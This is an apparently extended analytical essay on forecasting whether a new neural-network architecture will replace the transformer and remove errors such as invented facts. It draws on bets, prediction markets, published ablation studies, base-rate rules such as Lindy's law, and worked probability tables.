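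It is unclear which models count as transformers under the bet. One trader on Manifold asked about Jamba, a hybrid, and another complained that the bet's web page gave no details. A trader who contacted Rush reported that a mixture of experts counts as long as the experts are transformers. By the same logic, a looped transformer should count. Rush told Potts that he wasn't sure about a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks and would have to ask Frankle. Qwen3-Next, whose layers are mostly recurrent, is at least as hard to classify. If the leading model in January comes from a company that keeps its architecture secret, Rush and Frankle may not know enough about it to classify it.

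Other markets have similar problems. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the components that a transformer-like model must have, but its creator alone decides which model is the most capable. It stood at 63%, with only ten traders. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, traders asked whether Mamba and a design called Monarch Mixer were transformers. Another Manifold market is about whether transformers will be enough to reach AGI. Its draft rules treat a new architecture the same as any other technological breakthrough, so a new training method could count against the transformer even if the network hadn't changed.

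The bet also concerns which architecture leads, not how many errors it makes. Hybrids could take over because they are cheaper to run, yet recall rare facts no better than transformers, as was the case with Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3. If transformers stay ahead, better training can still reduce their errors. The bet does test how readily large companies change architecture. One trader on Manifold stopped betting on Rush because he expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

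### Researchers who think scale isn't enough

LeCun has since left Meta and launched a company, AMI Labs, to build an alternative to language models. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes two parts of his plan. One network, based on his 2022 proposal, would learn to make abstract predictions from video and sound. Another system would act and learn from the consequences. Together they could predict the likely result of an action before taking it and break a large goal into smaller steps. In one test, a robot using V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind, moved objects it had never seen before.

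If the plan works, it should help most with keeping track during long tasks, because a system that can predict the result of a bad step can reject that step. It is less clear why the plan would reduce invented facts. The first network saves effort by discarding details it doesn't need, and these might include details that nothing else in the text predicts, such as a stranger's birthday.

There are also reasons to doubt LeCun's plan itself. Learning from experience can be very slow. Waymo's driving software has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, and its cars still sometimes drive in circles for no obvious reason. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI argues that passively watching video can't teach a system how to act, so the plan depends heavily on its second part. So far, planning with such models has worked only on fairly short, specific tasks.

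More generally, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks scale is now so large that the field has to return to research, this time with big computers. But according to the article that quotes him, scaling still works and there is little hard evidence that it will soon stop. Both views could be right, since scaling could keep improving models without fixing some of their errors.

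A return to research also may not produce a new architecture. Reasoning models, for example, came from research on training. If Sutskever is right, we should expect new ideas, but we have little reason to expect them in any particular part of the system.

The case for a successor to the transformer often rests on efficiency. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* calls the transformer's worst properties structural. It cites a proof that attention can't avoid quadratic growth in computation unless a standard conjecture is false, and estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 320 GB of memory to store the keys and values for a million tokens. These are good reasons to look for a more efficient design. But Alman and Yu's theorem implies, under a similar conjecture, that any substantially faster design must fail at some tasks that a transformer can do, so a successor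 chosen for its efficiency could introduce new errors.

Most of these people benefit if others believe them. Fortune observes that bold predictions about AGI help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers. LeCun's company needs investors who think that language models will fall short. University researchers can't afford the largest training runs, so they have more to contribute if ideas matter more than scale. Rush admitted to Potts that he may be biased towards studying models over engineering. These interests don't make a claim false, but a statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. Rush made one of the few such statements when he predicted that he would lose his bet.

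### Three sizes of advance

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) is unusual in making a separate forecast for each weakness. It sorts advances into three sizes. Business as usual is steady research and engineering. A standard breakthrough is about as big as OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024, and a paradigm shift is about as big as the pretrained transformer.

They start from a definition of AGI that Khoja helped write. It compares a model with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

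Khoja and Hiscott think business as usual will be enough to solve hallucination. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, while Anthropic's Claude models gave far fewer and came close to the human rate. They reason that if one company can get the rate that low, the problem must be tractable.

This is a sensible argument, although it would be stronger if both companies disclosed their architectures. It also doesn't mention that Claude 4.1 Opus gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience because it declined to answer more often. That supports Khoja and Hiscott's forecast if the aim is fewer falsehoods, but not if it is a model that knows more.

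They expect only one weakness to require a standard breakthrough: the lack of lasting learning, which they call continual learning. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on it. A model can keep a long conversation in its context, but they consider this impractical over weeks or months and suspect that the parameters will have to change. They are encouraged by the large companies' attention to the problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that a model might update its parameters while it reads.

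An executive's list of ideas is weak evidence that one of them will work. Zhang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that learning from users could damage a model's existing abilities. Khoja and Hiscott call this the most uncertain of the remaining gaps.

Khoja and Hiscott don't think any of the gaps is likely to require a paradigm shift. Their case is weakest for predicting how the physical world behaves, which LeCun thinks may need a more fundamental advance. On IntPhys 2, where a model judges whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott say they wouldn't be surprised if ordinary engineering improved this, because progress in one area tends to help others. For visual reasoning, they have a measured trend from part of a test called SPACE, where the score rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o to 70.8% for GPT-5 in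 15 months, against a human average of 88.9%.

We also can't infer from the size of an advance which part of the system will change. The first reasoning model was a standard breakthrough in training and inference. A breakthrough in lasting learning could come from a new memory component like the one in Titans, a training method that protects old abilities, or software that saves separate parameters for each user. Only the memory component would clearly be a new architecture.

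Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10% of the score, so a model must earn more than half of the marks for lasting learning to score above 95%. The forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that a model will do this by the end of 2028. Hallucination falls under memory retrieval, another of the ten abilities. A model that was perfect at everything else could lose almost half of the marks for retrieval and still score above 95%, so the forecast doesn't imply that hallucination will have ended.

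### How earlier predictions turned out

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was an early neural network that learned by adjusting the strength of its connections. In the 1950s, the New York Times predicted that it would lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. By 1971, most of the field had turned to hand-written rules. Networks descended from the perceptron can now talk and write, but this took about six decades and many changes to their architecture, training and size. The researchers who gave up on neural networks misjudged which approach would last.

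Sceptics have also been wrong, and more recently. The AAAI report says that around 2020, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system with plain English statements about how a wise and peaceful person would answer. Developers soon did this, though the report warns that such methods are brittle. The claim about researchers is a recollection, not a recorded forecast, so it may exaggerate how widespread the doubt was.

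Sapient Intelligence made a claim more directly about architecture when it said its Hierarchical Reasoning Model could solve puzzles that language models could not. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, could solve most of a harder set of puzzles. The company had treated the failures of existing language models as limits of language models in general.

Some predictions are too vague to score. In early 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Amodei said that AGI could come as early as 2026. Neither statement can be proved wrong, because there is no test for "start to point to" and "could" allows for any outcome. A probability would have made Amodei's statement useful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more definite in September 2025, when he said that AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines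 by the end of 2026 or 2027, but scoring that prediction would first require a way to measure it.

| Prediction | Made | What had happened by early October 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The perceptron will lead to a computer that can walk, talk, see, write and be conscious (New York Times) | Late 1950s | Its descendants talk and write | Decades too early |
| Plain English can't guide an AI system's behaviour (most researchers, as AAAI recalls) | About 2020 | Developers use it for this purpose | Wrong |
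| Transformers will still lead in January 2027 (Rush, against his own bet) | October 2022 | The best open models were still transformers at the end of 2025, but hybrids have spread | Probably right |
| Factuality won't soon be solved (about 60% in the AAAI survey) | 2024 or 2025 | False answers are rarer but still common on hard questions | Right so far |
| Puzzles that defeat language models need a new kind of network (Sapient Intelligence) | 2025 | Language models solve most of them | Wrong |
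| Ordinary engineering will be enough for hallucination (Khoja and Hiscott) | October 2025 | OpenAI's share of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell from 49% to 19% | Promising, but the cause is unknown |
| Lasting learning needs a standard breakthrough (Khoja and Hiscott) | October 2025 | Models in ordinary use still have fixed parameters | Open |

Seven predictions are too few to show which side has the better record, especially since people tend to remember those that failed spectacularly. The vaguer forecasts also have an advantage, because "won't soon be solved" stays correct as long as any errors remain.

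Khoja and Hiscott's forecast about hallucination has held up well in its first year, but it is hard to score. They set no target for the error rate, and GPT-6 Astra, the model that lowered the rate to 19%, may loop some of its layers. If OpenAI confirms this, supporters of new architectures could cite the same result as evidence for their view. Only a comparison with an unlooped version of Astra, trained in the same way, could settle which side is right.

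## How to estimate the probability and the date

A forecaster can avoid the scoring problems in Khoja and Hiscott's forecast about hallucination by writing out the whole question before estimating anything.

### One question in full

The question below is about invented facts, but the same form works for other kinds of error.

> By 31 October 2031, will a publicly available language model, without search or other tools, answer at least 50% of 10,000 new factual questions correctly and fewer than 1% wrongly, and will a controlled comparison show that its architecture caused this result?

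The questions should be about as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, but their writers shouldn't pick them by checking which ones existing models get wrong. The model may answer "I don't know", but the 50% requirement rules out a model that declines nearly everything. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, a tester can accept at most 83 wrong answers in 10,000. On the revised AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon already meets the 50% requirement, but it would have to cut its wrong answers by more than four-fifths.

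The last part of the question requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure its contribution. Independent researchers would train the new architecture and a standard transformer on the same data, with the same amount of computation and equally careful tuning. They would train both at two sizes, with three runs for each network. The architecture counts as the cause of the improvement if, at both sizes, it gives at most half as many wrong answers as the transformer when both answer the same share of questions. Any design other than a standard transformer can qualify, including a hybrid or a looped model. If nobody publishes such a comparison by the end of October 2032, the question resolves as no.

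That rule makes "no" likely even if a new architecture works, because companies often keep their designs secret. A forecaster should therefore give separate probabilities for the error rate falling below the threshold, for a new architecture causing the fall, and for somebody proving it.

### Nine years without a successor

The simplest way to estimate when something will replace the transformer is to use only how long the transformer has already lasted. The blogger Scott Alexander did this in May 2026 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm, or basic approach to building AI.

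Alexander used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects the next advance of similar size in about nine years, and he gives a 25% chance of one within three years.

Both figures follow if we assume that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the transformer's reign. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of it. If the last quarter began today, the past nine years would be the first three-quarters, and three years would remain. In general,

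P(successor within t years) = t / (9 + t)

The formula gives 36% for five years, 50% for nine years and 75% for 27 years.

Laplace's rule of succession instead treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. After nine years without a success, the chance for the next year is 1/11, or about 9%. The chance of a success within the next t years is t/(10 + t), which gives 33% for five years, close to Lindy's 36%. Both rules use the same single observation, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

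One way to get a second observation is to start in 1997, the year the LSTM was published. This is the recurrent network that transformers later replaced in language modelling. By Laplace's rule, one replacement in 29 years gives a 27% chance of another in the next five. However, the LSTM was not the leading design for all of the 20 years before the transformer, so this start date is debatable too.

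The result depends much more on the kind of advance one counts. Alexander's list of landmarks includes modern deep learning in 2010 and chain of thought in 2024. The Lindy formula gives a 24% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within five years, and a 71% chance of one as large as chain of thought. Chain of thought changed training and inference, so a forecast about architectures shouldn't count it as a landmark. Someone who predicts "a new paradigm" without defining it could defend either number.

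Another objection is that researchers find the easy ideas first, so the next advance should take longer. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, which in practice keeps the intervals roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon add to it, so he thinks the Lindy estimate is more likely to put the next advance too late than too early. This is a reasonable reply, but the extra researchers shorten the wait only if they look for new architectures, and many are improving transformers instead.

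### What other base rates add

Another approach is to count how often technologies have improved abruptly. In an online debate about AI progress, one participant informally reviewed 50 technologies and found a plausible big jump in 12 of them (24%), including aviation, aluminium and radar. Another participant agreed that 24% was reasonable for a jump at some point in a technology's history, but thought the chance at any particular point was much lower. For example, if each history lasted 100 years, 24% overall would mean about 1.4% in any five-year period.

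A new architecture could also replace the transformer without an abrupt jump, if its first versions were only slightly better. The count is therefore a poor guide to when a successor will appear, and is more useful as a reason to doubt that an error will disappear suddenly.

Tests of proposed changes to the transformer are more relevant. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 40 of them in the same setting, starting from a network with 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly minor changes, changes that made the network larger or slower, or designs first developed in the same software the researchers used. To check for mistakes, the researchers contacted the creators of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the researchers'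 versions were correct.

One of the failures was the Universal Transformer, a looped model from 2018. Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations of it, but only two beat their first attempt and none matched the standard transformer. The improvement came from cutting the number of loops from 16 to 2 and making the model slightly larger. If GPT-6 Astra loops some of its layers, looping has become useful after failing this test. A bad result at one size is weak evidence that an idea will never work.

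Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar test of 19 newer changes on networks with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the standard network three times to see how much its scores varied by chance. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, because 19 tests at the usual 5% level have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false success.

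Only two changes passed, and training failed in all three attempts to use one of them in a model with 3 billion parameters. The other, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised average accuracy on 12 benchmarks from 48.3% to 49.2%.

A success rate of one in 19 is a good reason to discount any single announcement, but it doesn't make a better design unlikely, because researchers propose so many. If 20 independent ideas each had a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 64%. Zhao and colleagues left out state-space models and other replacements for the transformer, so their success rate applies only to modifications of the transformer.

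Their results also show why a forecast about errors has to be based on measured errors. Two of the changes made the network only 2% to 3% worse at predicting text but lowered its benchmark accuracy by 6 and 16 percentage points. Narang and colleagues likewise found that a network's performance at predicting text was a weaker guide to its accuracy on factual questions answered from memory than to its performance on two other kinds of task.

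Replacing an architecture can matter much more than modifying one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much less computation developers needed in 2023 than in 2012 to train an equally good language model. It traces a 3,360-fold saving to specific changes, of which the move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. Because savings multiply, the paper compares their logarithms, and on that scale the move to transformers accounts for 72% of the 3,360-fold saving.

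*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had given a much lower estimate. It credited the transformer with a sevenfold saving in computation, about 20% of the gains over nine years on the same kind of scale, or nearly two years of progress. The estimates probably differ because Gundlach and colleagues let the transformer's advantage grow with the amount of computation. In their experiments, LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computation as transformers to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The factor of 352 comes from extending this trend to about 10²² operations, which they assume was used to train a typical notable model in 2023. Their biggest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is very long.

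If the pattern is real, the transformer's successor may look unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some designs could do worse than existing ones at a small scale and better at a large one. But their study measures computation, not errors. Cheaper training lets a company build a better model for the same money, but we can't infer from that which errors the model will stop making. In the tally of errors that remained after earlier changes of architecture, no change clearly removed an error by itself.

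### From invention to adoption

Users won't see fewer errors until a company puts the new architecture into a product. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks the next delay would be shorter, because most of those five years went into scaling up, which the large companies have already done. But the delay could also be longer. If Astra uses looped layers, they reached a leading model eight years after the Universal Transformer.

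Hardware can lengthen the delay. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker warns that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try ideas that don't suit them.

Transformers suit today's chips because they mostly multiply large matrices. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how this advantage can reinforce itself, as a design that trains efficiently attracts more testing, better software and more investment. Its dominance then starts to look inevitable. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives text diffusion as an example of an approach that companies might neglect because their hardware favours transformers.

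*The Giant Hippocampus* acknowledges that none of this proves a better architecture exists. But it does suggest that the transformer's nine years of dominance may be partly due to the chips. It also suggests that the delay would depend on the design. A looped transformer or a hybrid can use most of the existing hardware and software, while a design that needs new chips would have to wait for them.

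Companies also need a reason to switch. Alexander argues that they won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving. If improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried alternatives researchers had already proposed. This argument fits poorly with his 25% estimate, because the Lindy formula doesn't account for whether anyone needs a successor. If training keeps reducing errors, the chance of a switch in the next few years should be lower than the formula implies.

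### Whether AI will speed up the search

AI systems could shorten the wait by doing some of the work. If they doubled the speed of research, three calendar years would contain six years of research at the old pace. The Lindy estimate for those three years would rise from 25% to 6/15, or 40%.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) describes a slow and a fast scenario. In the slow one, AI handles well-defined parts of research but doesn't produce the new concepts that further progress needs. Researchers looking for those concepts work only about twice as fast with AI's help. Breakthroughs as large as the transformer or the first reasoning models arrive once every few years.

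Amdahl's law limits the speedup in the slow scenario. Speeding up part of a job doesn't shorten the rest, so if AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the whole job still takes 55% of the original time.

In the fast scenario, AI tools design and run a huge number of experiments, some of which lead to lucky discoveries. AGI within three or four years would need at least one breakthrough a year as large as the first reasoning models. According to *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, one of these breakthroughs would probably have to make continuous learning possible.

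Recent progress doesn't clearly favour either scenario. OpenAI's models have improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-2, but those puzzles have clear right answers, and the slow scenario also allows for fast progress on such tasks. It would be stronger evidence if an AI system proposed an architecture that independent researchers found to be better than the transformer.

The findings of Gundlach and colleagues are a reason to expect less acceleration. If a new architecture shows its advantage only at large scale, researchers need large training runs to detect it. An AI system that produced ideas a hundred times faster would still have to wait for those runs, unless it could predict their results.

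### How soon a new paradigm could come

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to overtake language models. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, or between 2030 and 2050, though he stresses that nobody knows.

His main argument is that the human brain proves a better learning algorithm exists. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand that algorithm without success, so he doesn't think its absence today shows that it can't be found. He concedes that technologies with great profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier, but he gives a few examples of such breakthroughs, such as wheels on suitcases.

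Byrnes argues that a lot can change in five years, since the field went from having no large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. But he doubts that a new paradigm will arrive in less than five years, given where researchers are now and how fast they have been moving. He also doubts that language models will discover it, though he expects them to help researchers the way search engines and programming libraries already do.

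Readers disagreed about the timing in the discussion that followed. One saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next 5 or 10 years. Another replied that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime now costs roughly $200,000 and may cost $30,000 in five years. Many more researchers could then experiment at that scale.

The first reader asked why the computation in a human lifetime was the right comparison, when evolution used far more to produce the brain. The second reader agreed to give some weight to both comparisons, and put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20% if current progress stalled. By the end, the first reader wasn't sure they disagreed. They were discussing AGI, which is a more demanding target than a successor to the transformer.

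The reply printed first under *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a weaker version of the new paradigm would come first, and that developers would combine it with language models. The change would then be gradual, and its date would depend on how one defines it. Byrnes expects a sudden change. He thinks the new paradigm could go from seeming irrelevant to far exceeding human abilities within two years, and perhaps much faster.

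The AI Byrnes has in mind would learn continuously, so of the seven kinds of error it would most directly address the lack of lasting learning, though he doesn't discuss them one by one. He also observes that a person who hears something they don't understand usually notices and says "huh?". A system that reliably noticed its own ignorance would be less likely to invent facts. But developers have already taught language models to do this better, so it isn't clear that preventing invented facts requires his new paradigm.

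### Trends or causes

A forecaster also has to estimate whether an error will disappear without a new architecture. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) compares two ways of making such estimates. A forecaster can extend past trends, or work out what a task requires, such as data, computation and a suitable algorithm, and predict when developers will have it.

Erdil thinks trends are often more reliable for tasks that AI can already partly do, while reasoning from causes is much better for tasks it can't do at all. His example of a misleading trend comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2012 asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years. Extending their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. Similarly, a 2016 table of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, three of the abilities that mattered most by 2025.

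The first method suits invented facts because we can measure their rate. The share of questions that OpenAI's models answered wrongly on AA-Omniscience fell from 49% to 19% in less than a year. If it fell by the same factor every year, it would drop below 1% in late 2029. This estimate is fragile because it uses only the first and last of three results, and because much of the fall since GPT-5.5 came from the models declining to answer more often, which can't continue for long if the model must also answer half of the questions correctly.

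Lasting learning has no trend to extend, because Khoja and Hiscott gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero. Erdil's estimate for human-level AI shows how a forecaster might reason from causes instead. He takes the brain as proof that a suitable algorithm exists and asks how much computation it would take to find it. His lower limit is the 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations that developers have already used, and his upper limit is 10⁴⁵, the most that evolution could have used.

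He assumes the answer is equally likely to lie in any tenfold step between those limits. Developers' total computation should grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of roughly 15 steps and gives a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% to allow for mistakes in the model, then argues that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

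The estimate depends heavily on the upper limit. If it were 10³⁶ instead of 10⁴⁵, developers would cover three of only six steps, and the chance before halving would be 50%. Reasoning from causes can give a number when there is no trend, but the number's accuracy depends on the assumptions.

### A worked forecast

The inputs below are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own. If the deadline is five years away and a new architecture takes two years to reach a widely used model, researchers have three years to find it. The Lindy formula then gives a probability of 3/12, or 25%, for an adopted shift as large as the transformer. Smaller changes, such as hybrids, could also count under the model question, but the example leaves them out because they have had little effect on invented facts so far.

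The next input is the chance that the shift, if it happens, removes the error. This might be 0.6 for an error like misspelling, where the current architecture hides information that the model needs. With a 0.25 chance of the shift, architecture then contributes 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%. For invented facts, where a new architecture would help less, the chance might be 0.2, which makes the contribution 5%.

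Better training, better data or longer written working might also remove the error. If these other routes have a 50% chance of success, independent of what happens to the architecture, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.50) = 57.5%

If the contribution is 5% instead of 15%, the total is 52.5%. Two people could therefore disagree by a factor of three about what a new architecture would do, but by only five percentage points about the probability that the error will disappear.

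The table changes one input at a time, starting from the case with a total of 57.5%.

| Change | Contribution of architecture | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 57.5% |
| No delay before adoption | 21% | 61% |
| Four-year delay | 6% | 53% |
| Research goes twice as fast | 24% | 62% |
| Other routes have a 10% chance | 15% | 23.5% |
| Other routes have a 90% chance | 15% | 91.5% |

The chance of success by other routes matters far more than anything about the architecture. Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering will be enough to fix hallucination, so they would choose a high figure for that chance. Someone who thinks training has already produced most of the easy gains would choose a low one.

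The two routes are probably not independent. If companies adopt a new architecture mainly when other methods fail, the routes will tend to succeed in different circumstances. If the architecture has a 25% chance of removing the error when the other routes fail and a 5% chance when they succeed, its overall chance is still 15%, but the chance that at least one route works rises to 62.5%. If some errors are easier to fix than others, both routes will tend to succeed or fail together. Swapping the 25% and the 5% lowers the combined chance to 52.5%. Whatever the relationship between the routes, individual chances of 15% and 50% give a combined chance between 50% and 65%.

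We can estimate the date by repeating the calculation for later deadlines. In the next table, we assume that if the other routes haven't yet succeeded, they have a 50% chance of succeeding in each further five-year period.

| Deadline (October) | Architecture, if removal has a chance of 0.6 | Architecture, if 0.2 | Other routes | Total, if 0.6 | Total, if 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 15% | 5% | 50% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
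| 2036 | 28% | 9% | 75% | 82% | 77% |
| 2046 | 40% | 13% | 94% | 96% | 95% |

With the other routes alone, the error would have a 50% chance of being gone by October 2031. Adding a new architecture brings that date forward to late 2030 if it has a 60% chance of removing the error, and to mid-2031 if it has a 20% chance. With a new architecture as the only route, the probability wouldn't reach 50% until about 2073 in the first case and would never reach it in the second. A single date for "when a new architecture will fix this" can therefore be misleading, and probabilities for several deadlines are more useful.

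A "yes" to the model question also requires a published comparison as proof. If there is a 5% chance that a new architecture removes invented facts by 2031, and a 30% chance that someone then publishes that comparison, the chance of a "yes" is 1.5%. The chance that invented facts disappear by any means could still be above 50%.

### Evidence that should change the estimate

Forecasters should use new evidence to change a particular input, not just feel more or less optimistic. The table shows some possible changes, again with illustrative figures and a starting total of 57.5%.

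| Evidence | Input that changes | New total |
|---|---|---|
| A new design's lead grows with scale at equal computation | Adopted shift: 25% to 50% | 65% |
| Independent ablations find little effect on the error | Removal: 0.6 to 0.2 | 52.5% |
| A leading company confirms that it has adopted a successor | Adopted shift: 25% to 100% | 80% |
| The error rate stalls | Other routes: 50% to 20%; adopted shift: 25% to 40% | 39% |

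The first row assumes that a growing lead is three times as likely if a successor is coming as if none is. A 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by three makes them even, which is a 50% chance.

A win at one small size justifies a much smaller change in the estimate. Zhao and colleagues successfully trained seven promising modifications at 3 billion parameters, and all seven still beat the standard network. But their ranking changed considerably, and the best at the smaller size fell to sixth. Small tests can help show whether a design is worth pursuing, but they are a poor way to pick the best one. The work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests looking for an advantage that grows across several model sizes.

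Independent ablations are the best evidence of whether an architecture removes an error, if they measure that error. ARC Prize found that an ordinary transformer did almost as well as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, so a forecaster who had credited that model's success to its two modules should have lowered the estimate for similar designs. Some byte-level models nearly eliminated spelling errors, which is a reason to raise the estimate for spelling but not for invented facts.

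If a leading company adopted a new architecture, that would settle whether a shift had happened, but not whether it removed the errors. For example, if OpenAI confirmed that Astra uses looped layers, the forecaster would first have to decide whether looping is as large a change as the transformer was. Under a broad definition it might be, and the forecaster would then still have to estimate its effect on errors.

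A stalled error rate makes success by other routes less likely, but it gives companies a stronger reason to try a new architecture. In the table, architecture's contribution rises from 15% to 24%, but the total falls to 39%. The error is therefore less likely to disappear by the deadline, even though people who hope for a new architecture might welcome the stall as a sign that they were right.

Three more years without a successor would also be evidence, lowering the Lindy estimate for the following three years from 25% (3/12) to 20% (3/15). Byrnes would object to relying too much on such signs. If a new paradigm can go from obscurity to dominance in under two years, there may be no growing lead to notice, and not seeing one would be only weak evidence that nothing is coming.
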